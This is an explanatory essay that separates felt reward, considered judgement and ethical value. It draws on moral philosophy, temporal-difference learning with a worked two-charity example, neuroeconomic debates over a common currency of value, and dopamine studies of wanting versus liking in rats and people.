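# Psychological value and ethical value: how felt reward differs from the considered judgement of what matters

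## Two meanings of valuing

To value something can mean to be drawn to it or to believe that it matters. In ordinary conversation, people rarely need to separate the two meanings, because they are usually drawn to things they think worthwhile. But neuroscientists and researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of how systems learn from reward) use "value" for a quantity that a brain or a program computes, while moral philosophers use it for whatever is worth caring about, whether or not anybody wants it. Some writers think the philosophers' sense ultimately reduces to the scientists'. To assess that claim, a reader has to know which sense a writer is using at each point.

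People scratch itchy noses, so any theory that explains choice by reward, meaning the momentary signal from which a brain or program updates its estimates, must assign scratching a positive reward. Yet hardly anybody would list scratching among their values, alongside honesty or their children.

Suppose a donor makes two gifts. The first pays a child's school fees, and the donor receives a photograph and a thank-you note and feels good for days. The second goes to a large health fund and does considerably more good for people the donor will never see, but the donor receives only a receipt. Asked which gift was better, the donor immediately picks the second. In *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately*, Yudkowsky (2009) describes the same split for a billionaire. He thinks writing a $10 million cheque to a breast-cancer charity gives far less euphoria than being there when one person's life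 turns around. He therefore advises the billionaire to buy the warm feeling separately, for example by giving $10,000 to a struggling student about to drop out of college, and then to spend at least twenty times as much wherever each dollar does the most expected good. This advice makes sense only if the feeling and the good are separate things that cost different amounts.

Soares (2014), in *On caring*, offers a reason why felt reward and considered judgement differ. His sense of caring, calibrated for a circle of about 150 people, does not grow with the number of lives at stake, and he expects that saving the world would feel about as good as saving one person. Both essayists describe their own minds and offer no measurements. But the example requires only that such a donor be possible, and most people who give by standing order will recognise the description.

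The donor ranks the options one way by feeling and the opposite way by judgement. The scratcher has no such conflict, because the scratcher does not consider scratching bad or important.

### Is scratching just a very small value?

One could answer that scratching is a value, but a trifling one. Anyone responsible for another person's welfare who could relieve the itch without giving anything up ought to do so. On this view, people leave scratching off a list of their values because it is too minor to mention, just as they leave paper clips off an inventory of their possessions.

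This is partly right, but it does not explain what would satisfy the person. Someone with an itchy nose is just as content if the itch goes away by itself, but someone who badly wants children would not be satisfied by a pill that removed the wish. The wish for children usually comes with the thought that children are worth wanting, while the itch comes with no such thought. Neither strength nor time span explains the difference. A bad itch can crowd out almost everything else for a minute. Desires tend to concern the near future and values the more distant future, but a person can desire for decades to be a parent, and can value keeping a promise due this afternoon.

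A more careful reward-based account avoids part of the difficulty. In *What is the alignment problem?*, Wentworth (2025) proposes a model in which the brain treats its rewards as a noisy signal and tries to explain them by attaching values to things in the world. If rewards keep turning up around sports cars, and nothing already valued explains them, the brain attaches a high value to sports cars. Wentworth distinguishes a person's values from their dopamine levels and from the preferences they state or reveal through their choices. On this model, the pleasure of a scratch is evidence about a value, not the value itself. The nose case therefore counts against equating values with rewards, but leaves open whether they could be equated with something inferred from rewards.

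### Feeling, judgement and what matters

*Psychological value* is the weight something has in a person's feelings and motivation, whether or not the person endorses it. *Considered valuing* is judging, on reflection, that something matters, in a way one would defend. *Ethical value* is what matters morally, as distinct from what anyone feels or judges to matter, and it is the subject of considered moral judgement.

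Psychological value includes affect, motivation and desire, which are hard to define precisely. *Affect* is the umbrella term for emotions, moods and similar states. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, these states are all pleasant or unpleasant, a quality psychologists call positive or negative *valence*. *Motivation* is whatever moves a person to act or make plans. *Desire* is the state of wanting something, which typically shows in action, feeling and thought together.

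The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) illustrates that last definition with Nora, who wants tea. She will tend to make some, find the thought of it pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, and keep thinking about it, and having tea will seem good to her. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects is essential. The most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Rival theories define desire in terms of pleasure, attention, reward-based learning, or the thought that the thing is good.

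How different wanting looks from judging depends on the theory of desire. If to desire tea is to believe that tea is good, the two are almost the same. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie, two philosophers who favour a theory of this family, distinguish them more clearly. They hold that a desire is more like a perception, in which the thing *appears* good, and a person can believe that something is good without its appearing so. At the other extreme, philosophers often use "desire" as a technical term for any state that motivates. *Desire and Motivation*, a page in the online philosophy index PhilPapers, links this usage to the "Humean" view that motivation always requires desire. In this broad sense, the donor desires to give to the health fund even if they send the money with complete indifference, so the word carries no information about affect.

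Considered valuing can outlast feeling and motivation. In *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, Jahn and Beck (2023) imagine Barak, a devoted partner who becomes seriously depressed. He stops trying to resolve tensions, his partner's good and bad news hardly affects him, and he no longer gives her needs any special weight in his decisions. Yet when asked, he sincerely says that he values the relationship. According to Jahn and Beck, Barak has stopped valuing it if valuing consists in being disposed to act, feel and deliberate in certain ways, but he may well still value it if valuing consists in an underlying mental state that represents the relationship as valuable. They do not choose between these accounts, and think the choice depends partly on what one wants the concept for. On the definition used here, Barak still values the relationship in the considered sense, so long as he would stand by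 his answer on reflection.

But his saying so is not quite enough. Byrnes (2023), in *Valence & Normativity*, points out that stating a value aloud makes people think about how the listener will react. The values people profess therefore tend to be flattering and socially approved, even when the speaker is sincere. Byrnes accepts the word "values" for whatever people say when asked, and he expects such values often to have little influence on behaviour. Considered valuing is more demanding, because the person must also be ready to defend the judgement without an audience to please.

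Feeling can conflict with considered judgement even where morality is not involved, though moral judgements are the ones at issue here. A man who stays under the blankets past his alarm, knowing that he will miss his train and walk to work in the rain, judges that he is being foolish. His judgement is prudential, meaning that it concerns his own good. Feeling can also conflict with judgements of taste. *Velleman on Reacting and Valuing*, a commentary on the philosopher David Velleman, discusses someone who finds a thing funny while judging that it is not. It adds that the amusement can be out of line even with the person's own sense of humour, as when something they would not normally laugh at briefly strikes them as funny.

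A slaveholder might have thought at length about the suffering of enslaved people, concluded that it counted for little, and been willing to defend that view to anyone. His considered judgement would still have been wrong. Calling it wrong appeals to something other than his own judgement. Philosophers dispute what that something is, and some doubt that any moral standard exists apart from human attitudes. The term "ethical value" refers to whatever makes such judgements right or wrong, and using it doesn't require taking a side in the dispute.

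### An argument that changes the subject

An *equivocation* is an argument that uses one word in two senses and is valid only if the senses are the same. Feathers are light; nothing light is dark; so no feather is dark. Nobody falls for that one, because the two senses of "light" have nothing to do with each other. The senses of "value" are close relatives, which makes a slip much harder to notice. Let A be the gift that brought the photograph and B the gift to the health fund:

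1. This person's brain assigns more value to A than to B.
2. What a person assigns more value to, the person values more.
3. What people value more is what matters more.

It seems to follow that A matters more than B, which is the opposite of what the donor thinks.

In premise 1, "value" means a quantity in the brain. The premise sounds natural partly because researchers increasingly regard valence as the common currency of intuitive decisions, as the philosopher Carruthers reports in *On Valence*. Premise 2 moves from that quantity to the person's valuing, which a reader will naturally take to include the person's judgement. Premise 3 moves from that judgement to what matters, and so to ethical value.

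If "value" has the same meaning throughout the argument, the donor has no reason to accept all the premises together. If it means psychological value, premise 1 may be true and premise 2 is close to a truism, but premise 3 means that whatever moves people more matters more, which the donor would reject. If it means considered valuing, premise 1 is false, since this donor ranks B above A, and premise 3 means that people's reflective judgements are always right.

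To be valid, the argument must state each change in the meaning of "valuing." Let *w* be the weight an option has in the person's feeling and motivation, *j* how much the person judges on reflection that it matters, and *m* how much it does matter morally. Each only has to rank the options, so none needs a numerical scale.

- *w*(A) > *w*(B).
- If *w*(A) > *w*(B), then *j*(A) > *j*(B).
- If *j*(A) > *j*(B), then *m*(A) > *m*(B).
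- Therefore *m*(A) > *m*(B).

This version doesn't equivocate, but it contains two substantial claims that the single word "value" had obscured. The *psychological bridge*, from *w* to *j*, is the claim that what weighs more with a person is what that person, on reflection, judges to matter more. The *ethical bridge*, from *j* to *m*, is the claim that what people, on reflection, judge to matter more does matter more.

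### What each bridge would have to carry

Taken strictly, the psychological bridge fails for the donor as described, but its defender can respond in several ways. The donor may really value A and be giving the answer that sounds best. Byrnes's remark about professed values gives some reason to suspect this. Or the glow may be only part of the weight. Something evidently moves a donor who keeps giving to the health fund year after year, and the total weight might favour B after all. The defender can also make the weaker claim that weight is a fair guide to judgement most of the time.

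It is also unclear what *w* measures. Byrnes describes a smoker who wants to quit and who finds the thought of a cigarette attractive when focusing on the taste and the relief, but repellent when picturing the scene from outside, as one more failure to stop. Each thought has its own valence, and Byrnes expects both to occur at different times and to compete. If he is right, the brain may not assign a single number to A, and premise 1 is incomplete until it specifies which description of the gift the person had in mind.

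The content of the psychological bridge also depends on what valuing is. Jahn and Beck survey several proposals, including Gary Watson's, which ties valuing something to judging it good. David Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it. On his account, the bridge would require that people always want to have their strongest wants, but the smoker plainly does not. Michael Smith held that to value something is to believe it valuable. On his account, the bridge would require that people who strongly want something also believe it is valuable.

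The ethical bridge has its own problem when two people disagree. Suppose the donor, on reflection, ranks B above A, and the donor's equally thoughtful sister ranks A above B. If each person's considered judgement settles what matters, then A and B each matter more than the other. This problem is easy to miss because premise 3 refers to "people", whereas premise 1 refers to one person. A defender can say that things matter only relative to someone, or can restrict the claim to judgements made under ideal conditions, such as full information and no self-deception. Either change makes the bridge a different ethical thesis that needs its own defence.

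Some philosophers link attitudes to value in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* surveys theories on which the valuable is what it is fitting to desire, whatever people in fact desire. A desire can be fitting even when there is good reason to give it up. If wanting happiness made people less likely to get it, they would have a good reason to stop wanting it, but that would not show that happiness is undesirable. Philosophers who hold such a theory can say that the slaveholder was mistaken because his attitudes did not fit their objects. But that verdict depends on a view about which attitudes are fitting, and a record of people's actual attitudes does not supply one.

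The two bridges are independent, so a writer can find one plausible and doubt the other, as Byrnes nearly does. He thinks that the wish to see the oppressed get justice and the wish to sit down after standing too long are both built from positive valence, which goes back to innate drives. He also thinks that if there is a true morality independent of those drives, human moral reasoning would arrive at it only by luck.

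## Reward and value in reinforcement learning

The argument about the two gifts assumed that a person's brain assigns more value to gift A than to gift B. Reinforcement learning gives the most exact account of what this value could be. It distinguishes the reward an agent receives now from the total reward it can expect from now on, and an outsider might call either one "value".

### States, rewards and returns

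In *Reinforcement learning*, the philosopher Haas describes a framework in which an agent learns and makes decisions by interacting with an environment. The environment is everything the agent interacts with but cannot change at will, which often includes parts of its own body. At each moment the agent is in some *state*, *s*, and selects an *action*. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. The *reward function* assigns a number, the reward *r*, to each state or to each action in a state. Haas calls this number the state's "intrinsic desirability". In the formalism, this means only that the number doesn't depend on what comes afterwards, although the phrase sounds like a judgement of the state.

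An agent that went by the next reward alone would never plant anything. So the theory adds up rewards over time, in a sum known as the *discounted return*:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.81 to the sum. The *value function*, V(s), is the average discounted return for an agent that starts in state *s* and follows its policy. An agent seldom knows the true V, so it works with an estimate, the learned value, and improves it with experience.

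Haas uses coffee to illustrate the difference between reward and value. Drinking the coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but grinding has a high expected value because it leads to the drinking. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose textbook shaped the field, propose in their reward hypothesis that all we mean by an agent's goals and purposes is the maximization of expected cumulative reward. Even if they are right about what it is to have a goal, that leaves open which goals are worth having.

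### Learning from two charities

An agent could improve its estimates by waiting until the end, adding up what it got and comparing the total with its prediction. *Temporal-difference learning* is quicker, because it corrects each prediction by the next one. Haas borrows an example from Sutton. On Monday a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday the forecaster gives 60%. There is no need to wait for Saturday to conclude that Monday's figure was probably too high. The rule is:

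V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The arrow means "replace the old estimate with". V(s) is the estimate for the state the agent has just left, *r* is the reward it received on leaving, and V(s′) is its estimate for the state it has now reached. r + γV(s′) is a better-informed prediction than V(s) because it includes a reward the agent has already received. The bracketed term, the *temporal-difference error*, is the new prediction minus the old one. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of this error the agent adds to the old estimate at each step. If the estimates were all correct, the errors would average zero.

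Suppose a donor who learns in this way gives three times to each of two charities. Charity A sends thanks and a photograph, which gives the donor a reward of 1. Charity B sends nothing, so the donor gets only mild satisfaction from giving, a reward of 0.2, but each gift to B helps ten times as many people as a gift to A. Let α be 0.5, let both estimates start at 0, and let each gift end the episode, so that V(s′) is 0.

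| Gift | Error for A | Learned value of A | Error for B | Learned value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.05 | 0.175 |

Each gift halves the remaining error. After ten gifts to each charity, the estimates would be about 0.999 and 0.2, almost exactly the rewards the two charities deliver. But the calculation doesn't include the number of people helped, so further giving would never correct the ranking. The donor may know that B helps more people, since agents of this kind can also build models of their surroundings. That knowledge would change the learned values only if it changed the reward or helped to predict it.

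Value also spreads backwards to things that come before something rewarding. Suppose that before the fourth gift to A, the donor opens a drawer and finds the charity's leaflet, which brings no reward of its own. With γ = 0.9, the leaflet's value rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.875, or about 0.39. The grinding acquired value in the same way.

### Dopamine and prediction error

The update rule is relevant to human valuing largely because something in the brain seems to resemble it. The best evidence for this came from *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997), which drew on recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. The monkeys had to touch a lever when a small light came on, and then received a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, the burst came when the light turned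 on, and the juice no longer produced one. If the juice didn't arrive, firing fell well below its normal rate when the juice was due.

The rule predicts these errors. If the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, an untrained monkey expects 0 and gets 1, so the error is 1 − 0 = 1. A trained monkey expects 1 and gets 1, so the error is 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 − 1 = −1. The light itself produces an error of 1, because the trained monkey can't predict when it will come on, and its prediction of reward rises from 0 to 1 when it does.

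The same idea explains an older result with rats. Suppose a rat has learned that a light predicts food. If the light and a sound then come together before the food, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food and there is no prediction error to learn from.

The model needed an assumption about time to produce the dip at the right moment, so Schultz and colleagues gave the light a separate adjustable weight for every time step after it came on. They admitted that virtually nothing was known about how the brain tracks such intervals. Still, the errors matched the firing strikingly well, and much later work builds on this result.

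On this account a burst of dopamine represents the difference between what happened and what the animal expected, which is distinct from both the reward and the learned value. A donor who has come to count on charity A's photograph would show little or no burst when it arrives, even though the learned value of giving to A would then be at its highest. Whether dopamine has more to do with wanting than with liking is a separate question. Reward and value are also easy to confuse in the 1997 article, which describes reward as the "positive value" that a creature ascribes to something and then uses V for the predicted sum of future rewards.

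### A common currency

Neuroeconomists, who apply the tools of economics to the brain, usually mean something else by "value". They study how a person chooses between unlike things, such as a snack and a sum of money, and many think the brain first puts both on one scale. An option's position on that scale is its *subjective value*, and the scale is called the *common currency*.

Experimenters infer subjective value from choices. If a monkey prefers one slice of apple to three raisins, prefers six raisins to the slice, and is indifferent at four, then the slice is worth about four raisins to that monkey. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered monkeys different juices in different amounts, calculated the value of each offer in this way, and recorded from 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Some cells fired in proportion to the value of an offer, others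 in proportion to the value of the chosen juice, and others responded to a particular juice. In a later study, they found that the responses to a juice stayed largely the same whichever other juice was on offer, as expected if each juice has its own place on a scale.

Studies of people have produced similar evidence. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) pooled 206 brain-scanning studies with 3,857 participants. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the ventral striatum tended to rise with subjective value, both when people were deciding and when they received the outcome, and for money as well as basic rewards such as juice. A separate experiment, *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods*, scanned people while they made real purchases. According to the review *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with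 Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, activity in a single area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked what they would pay for money, trinkets and snacks.

The finding extends to charity. Hare, Camerer and colleagues (2010), in *Value Computations in Ventral Medial Prefrontal Cortex during Charitable Decision Making*, scanned people as they made donations. Activity in the same region rose with the subjective value of the gift, and the area overlapped considerably with the one that tracks basic rewards. Subjective value is what the gift is worth to the donor, not how good the charity is, so a useless charity that the donor prized should produce the same signal. Bartra and colleagues counted one outcome as higher in subjective value than another if participants preferred it, meaning that they would choose it.

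There is also some doubt about whether these signals reflect value at all. A large reward is both better and more exciting than a small one, so researchers who use only rewards can mistake excitement for value. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points out that overlapping signals for different goods are consistent with a common currency but do not prove it. Bartra and colleagues could partly separate value from excitement because penalties are exciting without being good. In the anterior insula and some other regions, activity was higher for both high and low values, which suggests arousal. In the two core regions, activity mostly rose with value.

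### Does the brain need a price list?

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) doubt that the brain normally chooses by computing economic value, though they accept that it can when it has to. They use "economic value" to mean the worth of a single item on a cardinal scale, where the size of the differences matters and any good can be compared with any other. In this report's terms, this is closer to reward than to learned value.

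A person choosing between an orange and a car doesn't need to assign a value to each. Someone who is thirsty takes the orange, and someone who has to get somewhere takes the car. In harder cases, people can use shortcuts such as the *priority heuristic*. They compare the options on the most important feature, choose if the difference is big enough, and otherwise move on to the next feature. Such shortcuts reproduce many of the oddities in how people choose, including steady preferences for A over B, B over C, and C over A, which no scale of value could produce.

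Hayden and Niv also question the evidence from neural recordings. Any quantity that influences choice will correlate with value, because experimenters calculate value from choices. Activity that appears to encode value might therefore reflect attention, vigour or the identity of the item. In an early study of the orbitofrontal cortex, cells responded weakly to option B when a better option accompanied it and strongly when a worse one did, which looks more like a preference between the options than a value assigned to B itself. This seems at odds with Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's result, though Hayden and Niv think most findings support their own view. They propose a stricter test. If the cells encode value, two offers of 0.1 ml of juice, presented together for the first time, should produce about the same response as one offer of 0.2 ml. As far as they knew, nobody had tried it.

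Hayden and Niv suggest that brains often learn policies directly. Suppose four actions lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A standard kind of algorithm, the *actor-critic*, can end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It has learned what to do, but nobody could tell from those weights that the fourth action was as good as the third. A donor who learned this way would come to give to charity A without having the figures 0.875 and 0.175 in their head. Hayden and Niv cite an experiment in which people learned to choose the better of two rewarding options and the better of two punishing ones. Later, when offered the worse rewarding option against the better punishing one, they tended to take the punishing one. This is much easier to explain if they had learned which option to pick than if they had learned what each was worth.

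Some newer evidence goes against the sceptics. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted monkeys' comparison of juices without changing the value of each offer. This result is harder to dismiss as mere correlation, although it doesn't replace the missing test of addition.

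The fullest reply is Sripada's *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026). Sripada argues that direct policy learning does use a common currency, but during learning, and not necessarily when the agent chooses. The algorithm strengthens or weakens an action according to the total reward that followed, and that total has to combine food, safety and everything else.

He makes a similar argument about shortcuts, citing experiments that suggest people choose among them by weighing expected accuracy against time and effort. In related experiments, people planned more carefully when accuracy paid better, but only when careful planning improved accuracy. A simple rule of trying harder for more money would not produce that pattern.

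Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, deny that there is any universal scale of value. They think people can compare options only by some more specific value, which depends on their goals or current state. Context effects, which make choices inconsistent, seem to support them. Suppose an employer is torn between one candidate with a better personality and another with a better work ethic. Adding a third candidate who closely resembles the first roughly halves how often the first is chosen, but barely changes how often the second is. Sripada replies that this refutes theories on which fixed values summarise consistent preferences, but not theories on which the brain builds up values while deciding. On the second kind of theory, attention moves between the two features. The two similar candidates share the wins when attention is on personality, while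 the other candidate still gets all the wins when it is on work ethic.

Sripada also argues that a learned policy conveys information about value because it picks out the best action. This argument seems weak, since by his own definition a common currency has to represent magnitudes, and a policy's weights of 0, 0, 1, 0 don't. His point about learning is much stronger, but Hayden and Niv had largely granted it, since they accept that reinforcement-learning models presuppose some common scale of reward. Sripada grants in turn that a person using a shortcut does not choose among the options directly by their value, and that the evidence remains contested. The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest, but they still disagree about how often people consult something like a value on a common scale when they choose.

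Premise 1 of the argument about the two gifts is therefore an empirical claim that could be false. The restated version required only a ranking, not prices, but people with circular preferences lack even a ranking.

### What "subjective value" refers to

Hartner (2014), in *From desire to subjective value*, argues that even if the brain contains subjective values, as neuroeconomists claim, they are neither desires nor beliefs that something is good. In the definition he takes from the neuroeconomist Paul Glimcher, subjective values are the average firing rates of particular groups of neurons, in impulses per second, that predict what an agent chooses. When people choose as economic theory says a rational agent would, these rates are proportional to expected utility, the theory's measure of how much an option is worth to the agent. When people depart from the theory, the rates still correspond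 to what they actually choose.

Hartner tries several ways of translating subjective value into ordinary terms. If it is desire, then the Humean view that motivation always requires desire is true but trivial. Every option has some subjective value, including the ones the person rejects, so the presence of desire can't explain the choice. If desire is instead utility, it fails as utility does, because people predictably make choices that no consistent set of utilities could explain. If subjective value is a belief about what an option is worth, it reverses the Humean view that beliefs need a desire to motivate action, because beliefs would now determine which desire a person acts on.

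The first of these arguments is a little hasty. A Humean can answer that the strongest desire wins, which is more informative than saying that some desire was present. Hartner replies that people do not always do what they most desire. The third argument shows that the translation doesn't help Humeans, but not that it is false. His historical point is more persuasive. The concept came from economics, where it was used to organise data about choices, and nobody designed it to capture what people ordinarily mean by "desire". He concludes only that desires and beliefs play no part in this particular explanation, not that they are unreal.

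Suppose the donor sends the money to B, even though giving to A would bring a warmer glow. Subjective value in this technical sense follows choice, so B should have the higher subjective value. Another donor might agree that B is better but send the money to A anyway, and for that donor A would have the higher subjective value. Subjective value is therefore not a reliable measure of either feeling or judgement, and Premise 1 could be true of the first donor's feelings but false of their firing rates.

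### Where the reward function comes from

All these theories must start from rewards. Schultz and colleagues note that design goals determine the rewards in engineered systems. For animals and people, the source is less clear, and researchers disagree about what serves as reward. In either case, the learner starts with a given reward function and learns how to get more of what it specifies.

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a set of slides for a talk, Sripada imagines an agent whose reward function ranks cheese above grapes. The agent may end up with grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which path leads where. But if it knows the paths and makes no mistakes, it will go for the cheese. Learning cannot change this priority, because the reward function determines whether learning has succeeded. A designer could add a second reward function to choose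 among candidates for the first, but then somebody has to specify the second. The designer could also tell the agent to do whatever morality requires, but could just as easily have told it to do whatever its selfish interests require.

Sripada uses this to argue that such agents are not truly responsible for what they do, and he leaves open whether humans are agents of this kind. He also labels some reward functions "good" and others "bad", though nothing in the mathematics corresponds to those labels.

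The same is true of the two charities. If the reward is the number of people helped, 1 for each gift to A and 10 for each gift to B, and everything else stays the same, the learned values after three gifts are 0.875 and 8.75, and the donor who follows them gives to B. Most people would call this an improvement, but the update rule works equally well with either set of rewards. Running it for longer would not help the designer decide whether to base the reward on the number of people helped at all, or whether to give more weight to those who are worst off.

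## Pleasure, wanting and felt valence

In the argument about the two gifts, each gift had a single weight in the donor's feeling and motivation. That is harmless as long as feeling and motivation rise and fall together, as many neuroscientists once assumed. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall that in the 1980s they too believed that dopamine produced pleasure. If it did, an animal without dopamine would no longer enjoy food and would therefore stop seeking it.

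Their experiments led them to distinguish two processes. *Liking* is the pleasure of receiving a reward. *Wanting* is a pull towards the reward, which often intensifies suddenly at the sight or thought of something connected with it. They write "wanting" in quotation marks because this pull differs from a considered wish, such as a smoker's wish to quit.

### Rats that liked sugar but would not eat

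An experimenter who measures only how much a rat eats can't tell liking from wanting, since more of either could make it eat more. But rats also react to tastes with their faces. They stick out their tongues rhythmically at something sweet, and gape and shake their heads at something bitter. Human babies make similar faces on the day they are born.

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, gave 28 rats a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons and ten others an injection without it. Most of the rats given the toxin stopped eating, even with food in front of them, and the experimenters had to feed them by tube. Twelve ate nothing on their own throughout the tests, which ended 17 days after surgery. The analysis included only these twelve, because the question was whether liking could survive once wanting had gone. Some had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the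 nucleus accumbens and neostriatum, two regions central to reward.

Once a day, the experimenters ran a little sugar solution or bitter quinine straight into each rat's mouth for a minute, filmed its face and counted its reactions in slow motion. The rats without dopamine reacted much as the healthy ones did. They still seemed to like sugar, although they would not have eaten it on their own, even when starving.

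Berridge and Robinson also showed that these faces were more than brainstem reflexes, which would continue whatever the rest of the brain made of the taste. They gave rats without dopamine a new and pleasant taste, followed by a drug that made them ill, and the rats learned to react to the taste with disgust. Rats whose forebrain no longer controls the brainstem don't learn this. Diazepam, a sedative that makes food taste better to normal rats, also increased the liking reactions of the rats without dopamine. The learned disgust also showed that at least some learning about rewards had survived without dopamine's prediction errors.

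Studies of people have found similar results. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes experiments that blocked or lowered dopamine in volunteers. The volunteers rated the pleasure of food, cocaine or heroin as highly as before, but said they wanted less of the food or drug.

Not all the evidence agrees. A rat drinking freely licks in bursts, which get shorter when the sugar solution is weaker. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* points out that some dopamine-blocking drugs also shorten them, as if the sugar had become less pleasant. According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, licking is a poor test of pleasure because the rat must first approach the food and choose to drink, which depends on wanting. This could explain why licking and facial reactions give different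 results, but only if the facial reactions are the purer measure of pleasure. The results with the illness and the diazepam give some reason to think they are.

### Rats that sought out electric shocks

If wanting and liking are separate, it should also be possible to increase wanting alone. Berridge and Robinson describe an earlier experiment in which electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus made rats eat eagerly. The rats' faces showed no extra liking for the food and, if anything, more disgust.

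Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, made rats seek out something painful. They put each rat in a chamber with a metal rod that gave a shock when touched. Whenever the rat came within two centimetres of the rod, a laser stimulated light-sensitive neurons in its central amygdala, a region that helps give things motivational importance. Control rats had the same laser but no light-sensitive neurons.

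The control rats touched the rod about three times on the first day and less than once on the third. On the first day they also spent about two minutes kicking bedding towards it, as rats do with threats. In the two groups that responded to the stimulation, rats touched the rod about 14 times a day and kicked little bedding at it. When a barrier blocked the way, they climbed over it and took a shock ten to twelve times in 20 minutes. On the fourth day the experimenters turned the laser off, and the number of touches fell by more than three-quarters.

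Pleasure from the laser does not easily explain why these rats kept touching a rod that shocked them. About 60% of them worked for the laser on its own, some intensely. But those that never worked for it still touched the rod about 14 times a day, compared with about 17 for the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant in such small groups. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, also paired the laser with a nearly identical rod that gave no shock. The rats showed no special interest in that rod, even though touching it brought the laser without the pain.

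Warlow and colleagues found that stimulated rats flinched at the shocks just as control rats did, so the stimulation had not simply numbed them. But a flinch doesn't show how bad the shock felt, so the shock experiments are weaker evidence about pleasure than the depletion experiment, where facial expressions gave a separate measure of pleasure.

Wanting and pleasure usually go together. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, describes wanting as normally depending on how rewarding something is, and notes that the exceptions often involve illness or artificial interference with dopamine. Enjoyment may therefore be a good guide to motivation in ordinary life, even though wanting something and enjoying it are distinct.

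### What addiction adds

In addiction, wanting and liking separate over years without experimental brain stimulation. Robinson and Berridge think that repeated drug use makes the dopamine systems of vulnerable people overreact to drugs and to reminders of them. This change can last for years after the person stops using, and it increases wanting but not liking. In a ten-year study of heavy drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady.

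Some patients with Parkinson's disease take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. By one estimate, up to 45% of them may develop strong new urges, which can turn into compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. Berridge reports that these patients don't seem to get more pleasure from what they pursue.

People sometimes don't notice that they want something. Robinson and Berridge describe cocaine users who could press one button for a very weak dose and another for salt water. The users pressed the cocaine button more, even though they felt nothing from either and insisted that both were placebos and that they were sampling them equally.

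So a motivational pull need not be a pleasure, or even a feeling. A phrase such as "the felt weighting of reward" conflates how much something pleases a person with how strongly it draws them. The donor's photograph may give a lot of pleasure. A standing order to the health fund may give little, yet still have enough pull that the donor keeps it at every review of the household budget. An addict who sincerely wants to quit differs from both donors, because the drug pulls strongly against the addict's own judgement.

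### Is a pleasant feeling a report or a command?

Even if liking is separate from wanting, it is still unclear what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant. A toothache and a bereavement have little in common except that both feel bad, and philosophers who study valence want to know what that shared badness consists in.

Carruthers defends *evaluativism*, the theory that valence represents how good or bad something is. The representation is *non-conceptual*, meaning that a creature can have it without a concept of goodness. He compares it to the sense of number. A person can see without counting that one flock has more birds than another, and so can animals that have no concept of number.

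His main argument is based on what valence does. The brain assesses things by their *adaptive value* (their contribution to survival and reproduction) or by signs that predict it. Valence results from these assessments, so it carries information about adaptive value. It can usefully guide choice and learning only because it carries that information. According to the leading theories of mental representation, a signal represents what it carries information about if carrying that information explains the signal's role. He concludes that valence represents adaptive value.

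In *Valence*, Barlassina defends *reflexive imperativism*, a rival theory he developed with Max Khan Hayward. On this theory, a pleasant experience has the content "More of me!" and an unpleasant one "Less of me!", where "me" is the experience itself. Someone who bites into a very hot pepper knows that it has done no damage, but gulps down milk anyway. Barlassina argues that if the unpleasantness only represented damage in the mouth, this knowledge should have stopped them from drinking it.

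Evaluativists can reply to the pepper example that a non-conceptual representation can persist despite what a person knows, just as two lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them. Barlassina's deeper argument is that people want to be rid of the pain itself. Someone with a twisted ankle wants the ankle to heal and also wants the pain to stop, but a representation of the ankle as damaged explains only the first desire.

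Carruthers can reply that people assess their own states as well as the world. He thinks a depressed person looks at a blue sky, feels nothing, and then finds it bad to feel nothing. In the same way, someone in pain could find the pain itself bad. This may be right, but it adds a second assessment to what seems to be a single experience. Most people in pain don't seem to need a further thought before they want the pain to stop.

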